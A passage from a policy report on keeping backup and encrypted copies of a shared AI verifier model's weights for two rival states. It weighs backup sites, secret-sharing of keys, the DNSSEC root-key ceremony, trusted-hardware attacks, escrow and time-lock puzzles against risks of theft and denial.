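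Continuous copying also works best over short distances. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee, records the Interior Ministry's view that recovery time approaches zero when the backup centre is within 50 kilometres. A verifier's weights seldom change, so they don't need continuous copying, and the copies can be on different continents.

The software around the weights changes, and so do the records of any open case. If the first site burns down 20 hours into a challenge, the second site needs State A's records, and State A may be slow to resend them. The parties could require State A to send encrypted records to both sites at the start, and the second site would open them only if it took over.

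The recovery time has to be well under 72 hours. NIST distinguishes it from the maximum tolerable downtime, which also has to cover the work that remains once the system is back. Suppose the second site takes over when the first has been silent for 24 hours, and the verifier needs 12 hours to process a case. That leaves 36 of the 72 hours to get the spare copy running.

### What has to be ready at the second site

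Planners classify backup sites by how much equipment they already have. A cold site has space, power, cooling and network connections but no computers. A warm site has some of the equipment, and a hot site has all of it and staff. A mirrored site is a full duplicate that receives every change as it happens. NIST rates set-up time only as short, medium or long, but South Korea's public health insurer gave the Korean committee its own recovery targets.

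| Backup arrangement | Recovery target |
|---|---|
| Mirrored site | 1 second |
| Hot site | 3 hours |
| Warm site | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Backup data stored off-site, with no standby system | More than 4 weeks |

These are one insurer's targets, but its standby system actually starts in 1.5 hours on average. Only the first two arrangements fit within 36 hours, so a verifier's second site has to be a hot site.

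A weights file that seldom changes doesn't have to be mirrored live, which should save a good deal of money. For 2026, South Korea planned to spend 212 billion won on live duplicates of 13 government systems, or about 16 billion won each, and 94 billion won on copying the stored data of another 121, or about 0.8 billion won each. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in size.

A hot site can hold a cold copy, with approved machines standing idle and the weights on a disk in a safe beside them. Reading the disk takes about three hours, which leaves plenty of time for inspectors from both states to open the safe together. An attacker on the network can't reach a disconnected disk, so the cold copy should have a lower yearly chance of theft than a running copy.

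Cold storage could change how many copies are worth keeping. In the invented example, with equal losses from theft and denial, a third copy did more harm than good. If cold storage reduced that copy's yearly chance of theft from 2% to below about 0.94%, the copy would be worth keeping. Nobody has measured whether a safe makes that much difference, and a safe gives little protection against the people who can open it.

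A cold copy would also survive a command that wiped every running machine, which protects the parties against sabotage. But Harack and colleagues expected each side to want the right to wipe the machines during a raid, and a cold copy conflicts with that right because the raiders would still find the disk in the safe.

### Moving two terabytes

If the second site has machines but no weights, somebody has to send it the weights. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed in bits per second gives the transfer time in seconds.

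| Connection speed | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years |

These are best cases, since real connections seldom reach their advertised speed. To finish within 36 hours, the transfer would have to average about 125 megabits per second, which is ordinary for an office. But the last row shows the kind of output limit that RAND and the SL5 draft recommend to prevent theft, and under that limit an emergency transfer would also take six years.

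No connection speed allows fast recovery without also allowing fast theft. If a connection can carry the weights to a backup site in 36 hours, a thief who controls it can take them just as quickly. The parties could install a faster connection that inspectors unlock only in an emergency, but that would give a thief a reason to cause an emergency.

A courier is a better option. A disk that takes 12 hours to reach the second site delivers data at the equivalent of 370 megabits per second, and the output limit can stay in place. However, customs officers can stop a courier, and the host government may require an export licence. The plan also fails if the only other copy was in the building that burned down or that soldiers have occupied. The parties should therefore put the spare weights at the second site before any dispute starts, which means accepting the theft risk of another usable copy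 from that day on.

### Finding machines that can run the file

A restored file is useless without suitable chips and software. NIST lists three ways to prepare for lost equipment: arranging priority delivery with a supplier, buying spares in advance, or using compatible machines that somebody already has.

Relying on priority delivery would be risky for a verifier, because the supplier's government could block the shipment and both states would have to inspect the chips when they arrived. Even without a dispute, buying equipment can be slow. South Korea's Interior Ministry proposed a five-day recovery target for systems with copied data but no standby servers. A member of the Korean committee objected that government purchasing rules would make the target hard to meet if new servers were needed.

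Borrowed machines may be unavailable when they are needed. NIST warns that a commercial backup site may have contracts with several customers and be unable to serve them all if one disaster hits many of them. The owner of a busy AI data centre might likewise have no free capacity on the day of a challenge. Borrowed machines might also have a different type of chip, whose rounding could change the verifier's wording or even its finding.

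Buying spares in advance is the safest choice, but unused equipment can become obsolete. The weights may stay the same for ten years while manufacturers stop making the chips and supporting the software that controls them. Each site would need to keep all the approved software with the weights, plus enough spare parts to last until the model's planned retirement.

### The 3-2-1 rule

Most advice about backups starts with the **3-2-1 rule**. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, recommends keeping three copies of any important file (the original and two backups) on two types of storage, with one copy off-site. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The 3-2-1 backup rule* traces the rule to Peter Krogh's 2005 book for photographers.

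The rule suits photographers because they mainly fear losing their pictures. A verifier's owners also fear theft, which the rule doesn't take into account.

The rule's three copies need only two locations. The original and one backup can share a building, so together they count as one copy in the earlier calculations. With the fewest possible sites, the parties would therefore have two copies by that count, which was also the best number when theft and denial caused equal losses. The match is a coincidence, because if theft were ten times worse, the best number would be one, but the rule would still require an off-site copy.

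Using two types of storage, such as hard disks and tape, protects against a fault that ruins every device of one kind. Keeping both at one site adds little theft risk if the same guards watch them. Parties who want an off-site copy can start from NIST's criteria for choosing a storage site, which cover distance, speed of access, security, building conditions and cost. They would also have to consider the host country's legal system and alliances.

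### A fire without an off-site backup

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement, because a 2022 fire at another data centre had shown the danger of keeping them near servers. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the national audit board blamed illegal subcontracting. Firms that lacked the required registration did the work without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends.

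All 709 systems at the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' working files. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, which used an early count of the systems affected, reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that, of these, only G-Drive had no backup. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that G-Drive allegedly wasn't backed up because of its size. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* (2026) blames backup equipment in the same space as the servers, and remote copying that didn't work properly.

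Size would not justify leaving a verifier without a backup, since G-Drive was more than 400 times as large as a two-terabyte model. The slow recovery of the other systems is more worrying, because they had backups. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), none of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere. Staff had to restore data by hand and wait for new equipment, and the cabinet didn't approve the first emergency money for it until 25 days after the fire.

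The centre also had no recovery-time targets. Staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems, and Financial News reports that 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that in October 2026 the government announced a goal of restoring its core systems within one hour of a disaster.

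Security rules had made the data centre less safe. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that fire officials planned an inspection five months before the fire, but a centre official turned them away because the server rooms were a security zone. A verifier site would have much stricter rules about visitors, so the parties would need to approve fire inspectors in advance. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, almost six times the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion.

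### A theft of off-site backups

LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, had the off-site backups that G-Drive lacked. In August 2022 a thief used an engineer's laptop to steal source code and technical information. The thief then targeted one of only four engineers who had access to the keys for the company's cloud backups. A flaw in a media program on that engineer's home computer let the thief install a keylogger and capture the engineer's master password.

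The thief copied data from the backups until late October. Investigators at first found it hard to distinguish the theft from normal work because the thief was using a real employee's login. LastPass had given access to far fewer people than the "few dozen" that some of RAND's experts wanted, but the thief needed to compromise only one home computer.

LastPass customers could still open their accounts, but the thief now had copies of their password vaults. The passwords were encrypted with a key derived from each customer's master password, while the addresses of the websites they used were not encrypted. Customers could change their passwords, but nobody could make the thief delete the old vaults, and a thief can keep guessing weak master passwords for years. In 2025 US investigators linked the breach to a theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency, although LastPass said it knew of no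 conclusive evidence of a link. That December, the British data protection regulator fined the company £1.2 million.

An off-site backup would have saved the South Korean officials' files, which were lost but not stolen. At LastPass, an off-site backup made it possible for a thief to get customers' passwords, though the customers still had them too. We can't tell from two cases which kind of failure is more common, and neither involved rival states, but both show that backups need as much planning as the main system.

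### Testing and deleting backups

People are less likely to notice interference with a spare than with a running copy. The operators of a running verifier may notice the same day if someone tampers with it or takes it offline, but if someone copies a disk kept in a safe and puts it back, the next inventory will show nothing missing. Cameras and numbered seals can help, as long as both states check them and the guards aren't working with the thief.

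An untested backup may be unreadable. NIST advises regular tests and, for the most important systems, a full exercise in which the alternate site takes over. But loading the weights onto a machine for a test creates another usable copy, often outside the normal safeguards.

Suppose a disk in a safe has a 1% yearly chance of theft, and the chance is ten times as high while the weights are on a test machine. Four two-day tests a year would raise the yearly chance to about 1.2%. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that tests add little risk as long as the engineers wipe the machine after each one.

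The parties can avoid most full restorations by testing the disk and the recovery procedure separately. At the safe, inspectors could connect the disk to a sealed reader that outputs only the file's hash. A matching hash would confirm that the file is intact. Staff could practise the recovery procedure with a harmless model of the same size. An unannounced drill would be more realistic. The Korean committee reports that South Korea's nuclear power company tests its recovery plans by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning.

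Old versions are another source of stray copies. If the parties replaced the model every three years and kept two copies of each version, they would have eight copies in the tenth year, with only two in use. The guards would probably watch the other six less closely, though a thief could still study them for blind spots that the current version shares. An old version is worth keeping for a while, for instance in case the new one proves faulty or a state disputes an old finding. The agreement could set a date for deleting it, such as six months after the new version enters service.

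State B then has to believe that the deletion happened. An inspector can check a disk of known size by filling it with random data and reading it all back. If the data matches, the disk has no room left for the weights. But some drives have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, so shredding the disk in front of both states is more convincing. If the disk only ever held encrypted weights, destroying every copy of the key would also work.

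None of these methods reveals a copy on another disk. Governments lose track of disks even in their own laboratories. 서울신문's *퇴사자가 하드 뜯어가도 몰랐다… 우주·항공 기술 유출될 판* (2026) reports that a South Korean audit found state research institutes unable to account for some hard drives that departed staff had used. One employee had taken out about 60,000 files from security-sensitive projects without deleting them. A rival's inspectors would have far less access than those auditors had.

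Adding a copy is much easier than removing one, because a state that has held a copy can never prove that it kept no duplicate. Parties who can't decide between two copies and three could therefore start with two and prepare a third site with approved machines but no weights. They can send a disk there later if both states agree.

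## Encrypted copies with a split key

A third site could hold the weights from the first day if nobody there could read them. The parties would encrypt the weights once and store the encrypted file at every site. They would split the key among several custodians so that none of them could open the file alone.

The key is much easier to move than the weights. AES, the standard cipher, uses keys of up to 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which fit on one line of text. Under the output limit, sending out the weights would take six years, but sending out a 32-byte share of the key would take about three milliseconds. A share is also short enough for an employee to steal by photographing or memorizing it.

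### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Doing this with padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's threshold scheme instead uses algebra to divide a secret into n shares so that any k shares are enough to recover it, while k − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely.

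The simplest useful case lets any two of three custodians recover the secret. The secret is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point doesn't.

Suppose the secret is 9. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a prime number larger than the secret, here 13, so that 14 becomes 1. A machine picks a random slope, say 5, and works out the shares:

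share for custodian x = 9 + 5x, keeping the remainder after division by 13

- Custodian 1 gets 14, which becomes 1.
- Custodian 2 gets 19, which becomes 6.
- Custodian 3 gets 24, which becomes 11.

If custodians 1 and 2 meet, they can work out that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. One step back from custodian 1's point gives 1 − 5 = −4, and adding 13 gives the secret, 9. Custodian 1 alone knows only that the line has height 1 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, 1 with a slope of 0, or 2 with a slope of 12. Exactly one slope fits each of the 13 possible secrets, and the machine was equally likely to pick any slope, so custodian 1's share contains no information about the secret and a faster computer would not help.

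The machine uses a parabola instead of a line to require three shares, and a polynomial of degree k − 1 to require k shares. A real key needs a much larger prime, unless the machine cuts the key into blocks and splits each one separately.

The basic scheme doesn't show whether a custodian has handed in a false share. The parties would find out when the file failed to decrypt into weights with the approved hash. They could then try other combinations of shares until one worked, a method *CDStore* (Li, Qin and Lee, 2015) suggests for data spread across several cloud companies. If only two of three custodians respond and one gives a false share, the parties can't recover the key, just as if that custodian had refused.

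### Splitting the key instead of the weights

Applying Shamir's scheme directly to the weights would avoid the need for encryption, but each custodian of a two-terabyte model would have to hold a two-terabyte share. In a perfect threshold scheme, a share must be at least as large as the secret, a known result that *Secure Distributed Storage* (Chou and Kliewer, 2024) builds on.

Three such shares of the weights take up no more disk space than three encrypted copies, but recovering the model from them takes longer. One site would have to receive a second two-terabyte share from another, which takes as long as sending the whole model. A site that already holds an encrypted copy needs to receive only a 32-byte share of the key.

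Sending out the shares in the first place raises the same difficulty. *Communication and Privacy Trade-Offs in Distributed Storage With Shared Secret Keys* (Keshvari and Chou, 2026) studies an owner who must send shares over a public line and wants secrecy that no amount of computing power can break. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the owner and each custodian must already share a random secret as long as the file. That secret would be two terabytes for the weights, but only 256 bits for the key.

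Michael Rabin's method in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989) produces smaller pieces. It splits a file into n pieces, each 1/m the size of the file, and any m of them can rebuild it. But according to Li and colleagues, even one stolen piece can reveal something about the file.

*Survivable information storage systems* (Wylie, Bigrigg and colleagues, 2000) introduced PASIS, a storage system from Carnegie Mellon University that offers a compromise. Stanton explains in *Securing Data in Storage* that the owner chooses three numbers, p, m and n. The system makes n shares of a file. Any m of them can rebuild it, and fewer than p reveal nothing. With p = 2, m = 3 and n = 4, each share of a two-terabyte model would be one terabyte. A thief would learn nothing from one share but would get about half the information in the file from two. PASIS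 does not encrypt files, though a user can add encryption.

The table compares the methods for a two-terabyte model that any two of three custodians can recover.

| Method | Each custodian stores | One custodian alone learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme on the weights | 2 TB | Nothing |
| Rabin's dispersal of the weights | 1 TB | Up to half of the information |
| Encrypt, disperse the encrypted file, split the key | 1 TB and 32 bytes | Nothing, unless the cipher fails |
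| Encrypt, copy the whole encrypted file, split the key | 2 TB and 32 bytes | Nothing, unless the cipher fails |

The third method, a standard combination of Rabin's and Shamir's ideas, suits a company with a huge archive. For a verifier, copying the whole encrypted file is better, because the third method would save only three terabytes of disk space in total, which costs very little, and a site would need a second site's data before it could start. *Selecting the right data distribution scheme for a survivable storage system* (2001), a paper from the PASIS project, concludes more generally that no scheme is right for all systems.

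Encryption has one weakness that Shamir's scheme lacks. A thief can keep an encrypted file for decades and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to weaken. *POTSHARDS*, a design for very long-term archives, avoids encryption for this reason and splits the data itself. For a verifier that retires after ten years, mishandling of the key is probably a greater danger than advances in codebreaking. *Data Protection* (Memmi, Kapusta and colleagues, 2016) warns that too many people can learn a key over time, and that its owner can lose it.

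### The example with a split key

With a 2-of-3 key, the parties lose access only if at least two custodians become unavailable, and a thief has to rob at least two of them. With the example's 10% for denial (u) and 2% for theft (t), this gives:

chance of denial = 3u²(1 − u) + u³ = 2.8%

chance of theft = 3t²(1 − t) + t³ = 0.12%

Both risks are lower than with one usable copy, and keeping more usable copies cannot lower both. The next table adds two larger arrangements and the expected yearly loss, with the smaller of the two losses again set at 100.

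| Arrangement | Denial | Theft | Equal losses | Theft ten times worse | Denial ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 usable copy | 10% | 2% | 12.0 | 30.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 usable copies | 1% | 3.96% | 5.0 | 40.6 | 14.0 |
| 3 usable copies | 0.1% | 5.88% | 6.0 | 58.9 | 6.9 |
| 2-of-3 key | 2.8% | 0.12% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| 3-of-5 key | 0.86% | 0.008% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 2-of-5 key | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

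A 2-of-3 key is a poor choice if denial is ten times as bad as theft, because the parties lose access almost three times as often as with two usable copies. A 2-of-5 key, which adds two custodians but still requires only two shares, solves this problem and does better than any number of usable copies in all three cases.

These figures assume that each custodian has the encrypted file and approved machines to run it, since a key alone can't produce a finding. They also assume that thieves already have the file. More importantly, they leave out a good deal of risk that arises while the model is running.

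A share might be easier to steal than a two-terabyte disk. But if thefts are independent, each share of a 2-of-3 key would need a yearly theft risk above about 8.4% before the total risk exceeded the 2% for one usable copy. The parties therefore have some room for error.

The risk also grows over time, because a thief who takes one share this year can take another in 2035. Over ten years, the chance of losing at least two of three shares is 8.8%. Shamir's remedy is to replace the shares from time to time by drawing a new random line through the same secret. Old and new shares lie on different lines, so a thief can't combine them. With new shares every year, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%.

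Replacing the shares works only if the custodians destroy their old ones, because two old shares from the same year still reveal the key. Neither state can check that a custodian hasn't kept a copy of a 32-byte share. The parties can also change the threshold and the group of custodians without reassembling the key, using the method in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing). If a neutral host joined State A's alliance, the parties could use this method to give the host's role to someone else.

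### The smallest number of custodians

Suppose the parties want the key to stay secret even if any c custodians pool their shares, and to stay within reach even if any d custodians refuse to help. The c conspirators must fall at least one share short, so k has to be at least c + 1. After d custodians refuse, the other n − d must still have enough shares, so n − d has to be at least k. Together these give:

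n ≥ c + d + 1

Protecting the key against one conspirator and one refusal takes three custodians, and protecting it against two of each takes five. Shamir's recommended setting is n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of custodians and k is the number needed to rebuild the key. It protects against equal numbers of conspirators and refusals.

Two rival states can't secure both secrecy and availability by splitting the key only between themselves. If each holds one share, a threshold of one lets either state read the weights alone, and a threshold of two lets either block the other. Giving one state extra shares doesn't help, because if State B can open the file when State A refuses to cooperate, it can also open it at any other time. To have both, the states need a third custodian.

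The bound takes c as given, but nobody can verify how many custodians will conspire. Two custodians can combine their shares in private without being detected. If State A can give orders to two of the three, it can read the weights and deny them to State B. The parties should therefore count governments that act independently instead of counting shares. A refusal to supply a share is at least visible, and the agreement could limit its effect with a mechanism that releases the missing share after a delay.

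The risks also depend on who holds the shares. Suppose State A, State B and a neutral body hold one share each of a 2-of-3 key, and State A turns hostile. State A needs only one more share, and it has a 3.96% yearly chance of stealing at least one of the other two (1 − 0.98²). If it withholds its own share, State B depends on the neutral body, which has a 10% chance of being unavailable. A single usable copy at the neutral site would carry the same risk of denial but only a 2% yearly risk of theft. The split key's remaining advantage is that the neutral body can't read the weights by itself.

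Three neutral custodians would bring the risk of unavailability back to 2.8% and the risk of theft back to 0.12%. If both states insist on holding shares, each could hold one alongside the three neutral custodians, with any three of the five shares needed to rebuild the key. A hostile State A would then have a 0.23% chance of stealing the other two shares it needs, and State B would have a 2.8% chance of being unable to get shares from two neutral custodians. Finding three neutral bodies that both states accept may be harder than the cryptography.

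### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on a split secret since 2010. When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures can show whether someone has forged the answer. Computers check these signatures using a chain of keys with the root key at the top. IANA manages the root key as part of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

IANA keeps the root key inside hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key. The modules are in safes at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A speaker in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) said that each site has a spare module and that duplicates exist on the other side of the country.

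The modules work only with credentials from "cryptographic officers", 14 volunteers from the internet community, seven for each site. About four times a year, some of them fly to one of the sites for a ceremony where they watch the staff use the root key to sign other keys. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings the key to a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the signing. Three officers are enough, but IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says the organisers call more than three in case of problems such as delayed flights.

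Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares, and any five of them can rebuild the key that decrypts the modules' backups. This report proposes essentially the same arrangement for the verifier. The threshold can be chosen to suit the task. Routine signing requires any three of seven officers, so the system tolerates four absences but only two conspirators. Recovery should happen very rarely, so it can use a threshold of five, which tolerates only two absences but protects against as many as four conspirators.

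On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo could not open one of the safes. Schneier (2020), in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, quotes an account in which part of the lock would not retract. Officers had already flown in, and the ceremony also missed its reserve date on Thursday. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that the ceremony might move to a complete replica of the facility in Virginia. That site has its own officers, so a move would presumably have meant flying in different people.

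Workers started on the safe on Friday morning. The next day, Davies (2020) announced that they had opened it and were fitting a new lock, and that the ceremony would begin at about midnight UTC, about 75 hours late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) describes no threat to the material in the safe, and the delay did no harm because IANA prepares signatures well ahead. A verifier with a 72-hour deadline would have missed it by about three hours, even though every officer was willing to help. The parties should therefore give each custodian a tested way to use their share at a second site, and include a jammed lock in one of their drills.

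The two sites protect the root key against fires and broken locks but not against an order from the US government, which has authority over both. Some of the recovery shareholders come from other countries, but their shares would be of little use if the same order closed the sites that hold the encrypted backups. A 2008 diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows an alternative design in which several separate organisations act as root key operators, each with a share of the key. Two rival states sharing a verifier would need something closer to this design, with the encrypted files also spread across several countries.

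Custodians can also fail at the same time. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, four representatives sent their box keys to the staff, who then held more than the three they needed (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020).

### The WikiLeaks cables

Encrypted copies are safe to distribute only while the key stays secret. In 2010 WikiLeaks gave the Guardian an encrypted file of American diplomatic cables. The Register's *All WikiLeaks' secret US cables are on BitTorrent in full* (2011) describes how the journalist David Leigh persuaded WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, to give him the passphrase. Leigh then printed the passphrase in a book published in early 2011.

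The Guardian had received its file from a temporary web address. But *Guardian calls on WikiLeaks to scrap 'grossly irresponsible' release plans* reports that two versions of the file later reached BitTorrent, where anyone who found them could open them with the printed passphrase. *WikiLeaks publishes all 251,000 US embassy cables* says the BitTorrent file was reportedly different from the Guardian's but protected by the same passphrase. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole archive without removing the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats.

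Associated Press' *WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that WikiLeaks accused Leigh of revealing the passphrase. The Guardian called the accusation nonsense and blamed WikiLeaks. Both had made mistakes, but publishing the passphrase or having the encrypted file on BitTorrent would have been fairly harmless alone, because anyone wanting to read the contents needed both.

Nobody broke the encryption, and changing the passphrase afterwards would have protected only new copies. After a leak, a verifier's owners could likewise encrypt their own files again under a new key, but the old key would still open every copy already taken.

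The parties can limit the damage from a leaked key by encrypting each site's file with its own key and splitting each key separately. A leaked key would then open only the copies taken from that site. The custodians would have a few more 32-byte shares to look after. The parties should also guard the encrypted files and keep them off public networks, so that a thief needs both a file and its key.

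Splitting the passphrase among several people would not have prevented this leak if Leigh had still received all of it to read the cables. Someone who uses a secret usually needs all of it at that moment, and so does a machine that runs the verifier.

### When the verifier has to run

AI chips can't run encrypted weights directly, so a machine has to collect enough shares, rebuild the key, decrypt the file and load the model. That machine then holds a usable copy. Shamir describes the same step in his example of a company whose device reads three executives' cards, creates a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. Memmi and colleagues believe that any complete system will need specially protected hardware at some point, because the information is readable wherever a machine encrypts or decrypts it. The weights are therefore also readable on the machine that first encrypts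 them and splits the key, so inspectors from both states should watch it being wiped.

The split key helps less the longer the model runs, because the weights are readable while it is loaded. Suppose the parties load it only for challenges, four times a year for three days each. If a site's 2% yearly chance of theft were spread evenly over the year, those 12 days would add about 0.07 percentage points to the 0.12% from the split key. The real addition could be larger, because an insider can prepare for months and wait for a day when the weights are readable.

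If one site runs the verifier all year, the chance of theft returns to just over 2%. But the other two sites can still hold encrypted copies as spares, with any two of the three sites able to rebuild the key. The parties then lose access only if the running site fails and at least one of the others fails too:

chance of denial = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9%

With equal losses, the expected yearly loss is 3.9, compared with 5.0 for two usable copies and 2.9 for a 2-of-3 key whose model never runs. So encrypted spares help even when the verifier is always on, because they reduce the risk of denial without creating another place where the weights are permanently readable.

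### Physical attacks on protected processors

The parties could run the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of a processor. Duddu and He based their 2026 system on this kind of environment. The custodians would send their shares of the key only after remote attestation had shown that the machine was running the approved program. In principle, the machine's operators would never see the key or the weights.

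In 2025 a team including researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that this protection fails against people with physical access to the machine. They built a device called Battering RAM from about $50 worth of parts. It sits between the processor and DDR4, an older type of memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory, then redirects data so that an attacker can reach the protected area. The attack worked against sealed environments from both Intel and AMD.

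A second group, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the traffic between processor and memory in an attack named WireTap. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. The group used these repetitions to recover the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. Later that year, researchers extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail, with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail affected current Intel and AMD products. It also undermined attestations for Nvidia's AI chips, because those attestations depend partly on the processor beside the chips.

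Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to stop physical attacks. The weakness comes from how the memory encryption works, so a software update can't fully remove it. The risk may be acceptable for a cloud customer, since an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre, but a host government that guards the data centre already has access to it.

A stolen attestation key is particularly dangerous when the decryption key is split among custodians. The thief could set up an ordinary computer, forge a message identifying it as a sealed machine running the approved program, and ask the custodians for their shares. All of them might send their shares in good faith. The custodians therefore need some evidence that doesn't come from the chip. Inspectors from both states could check the machine for added parts, seal it, and stay beside it until the staff have wiped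 the key and the weights, much as people watch a root key ceremony in person.

Hardware security modules resist physical attack much better, and many erase their contents if someone opens the case. They can protect a custodian's share between disputes. But they are built for keys and short calculations and can't run a two-terabyte model.

### Computing on the shares

In theory, the custodians could use secure multi-party computation to run the verifier without reassembling the weights. Each custodian's servers would hold a share of the weights and a share of the input. Addition is easy, because each server can add its own shares to get a share of the sum. Multiplication and the other steps of a language model require the servers to exchange random-looking messages many times. At the end they combine their shares of the answer, and nothing else becomes readable. State A's secret records would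 get the same protection as the weights.

This method is slow. In 2023 a team at the Chinese company Ant Group reported that its system PUMA, running on three servers, needed about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take 83 hours, so even this small model would miss the 72-hour deadline. Systems that use graphics chips have since become much faster, but a two-terabyte verifier has about 140 times as many weights. If the time per token grows in proportion to the number of weights, a system a hundred times faster than PUMA would still need about five days for the same chain of reasoning.

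PUMA also assumes that all three servers follow the rules and that no two of them pool their data. Rival states would want protection against servers that break the rules, which adds computing overhead. The limit on custodians also applies to joint computation, because if the calculation can finish without State A's server, the remaining servers together hold enough to reconstruct the weights.

Joint computation is already practical for small tasks. For example, the custodians could split a signing key and sign each finding together, without any machine ever holding the whole key. A thief who broke into one custodian's building could not forge a finding or stop the others from signing a real one.

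## Dead-man release when one side stops cooperating

A custodian who withholds a share of a split key can lock the others out if they have no substitute for it. A dead-man release gives them a substitute secret when an expected signal stops. The name comes from the handle in a train cab that stops the train if the driver lets go.

*Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access to NSA servers?*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, describes a simple dead-man release. The owner of a secret keeps sending signed messages to a program whose code anyone can read. If the messages stop, the program releases the secret, presumably encrypted so that only chosen recipients can read it.

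The parties to a verifier would have to choose which secret to release, who receives it, and which signal triggers the release when it stops. If the signal is a daily message from State A saying it is cooperating, State A can send it and still block every finding. A test finding from the verifier is a better signal, because blocking the verifier would also stop the signal.

The secret could be the weights, the key or one share of the key. The weights or the key could give the recipient a usable copy permanently, whereas one share would be useless by itself. The recipient could be State B, all the parties or the public. A public release would avoid an argument over who deserves the secret, but it would also give thieves access to it.

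Unlike a backup, which stays in its safe until somebody decides to use it, a dead-man release goes ahead unless somebody prevents it. It may therefore give the secret away when nobody knows what is happening.

### Escrow

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, and a contract lists the events that entitle the customer to the code, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Typically the supplier has some time to object to the release, and an arbitrator or court settles any dispute.

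An escrow agent could hold a verifier's key on similar terms. The parties would have to trust the agent not to leak the key, and trust whoever decides whether a denial has occurred. Human judgement helps catch false alarms, but it is slow, and State A could object to every claim. The contract could give the arbitrator ten days to rule and let the release go ahead if the arbitrator misses the deadline.

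Governments can also interfere with escrow. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The Stack pointed out that Microsoft didn't specify which code. Having a copy abroad before trouble starts removes one obstacle, but a contract can't override an export order, and the order against Fable 5 also covered transfers of copies already abroad.

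### Time-lock puzzles

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a way to delay a release without an agent. A key is hidden behind a calculation that takes a known number of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A thousand computers would therefore finish hardly any sooner than one, although a faster computer would finish sooner.

The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. The solver takes a starting number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by the product, and repeats this a set number of times. The maker adds the key to the final number and publishes the sum, so anyone who finishes the calculation can subtract the final number from the sum to get the key.

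Suppose the primes are 11 and 23, so their product is 253. Starting from 2, eight squarings modulo 253 give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31. If the key is 100, the maker publishes 100 + 31 = 131.

The maker can use the primes to skip most of the squarings in a long puzzle. In the small example, eight squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁸, or 256. Someone who knows the primes can divide 256 by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1), or 220, and use the remainder, 36, as the exponent instead. Dividing 2³⁶ by 253 also leaves 31. This saves little here, but in a puzzle with trillions of squarings it cuts the work to a few thousand steps. Anyone who kept the primes could open the puzzle at once, so the parties would have to watch the maker's machine being wiped.

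The harder problem is predicting how fast the solver's computer will be. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 that was supposed to last 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019 after roughly 80 trillion squarings. This took him three and a half years on one core of an ordinary processor. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, reports that a second team using specially configured chips needed only two months.

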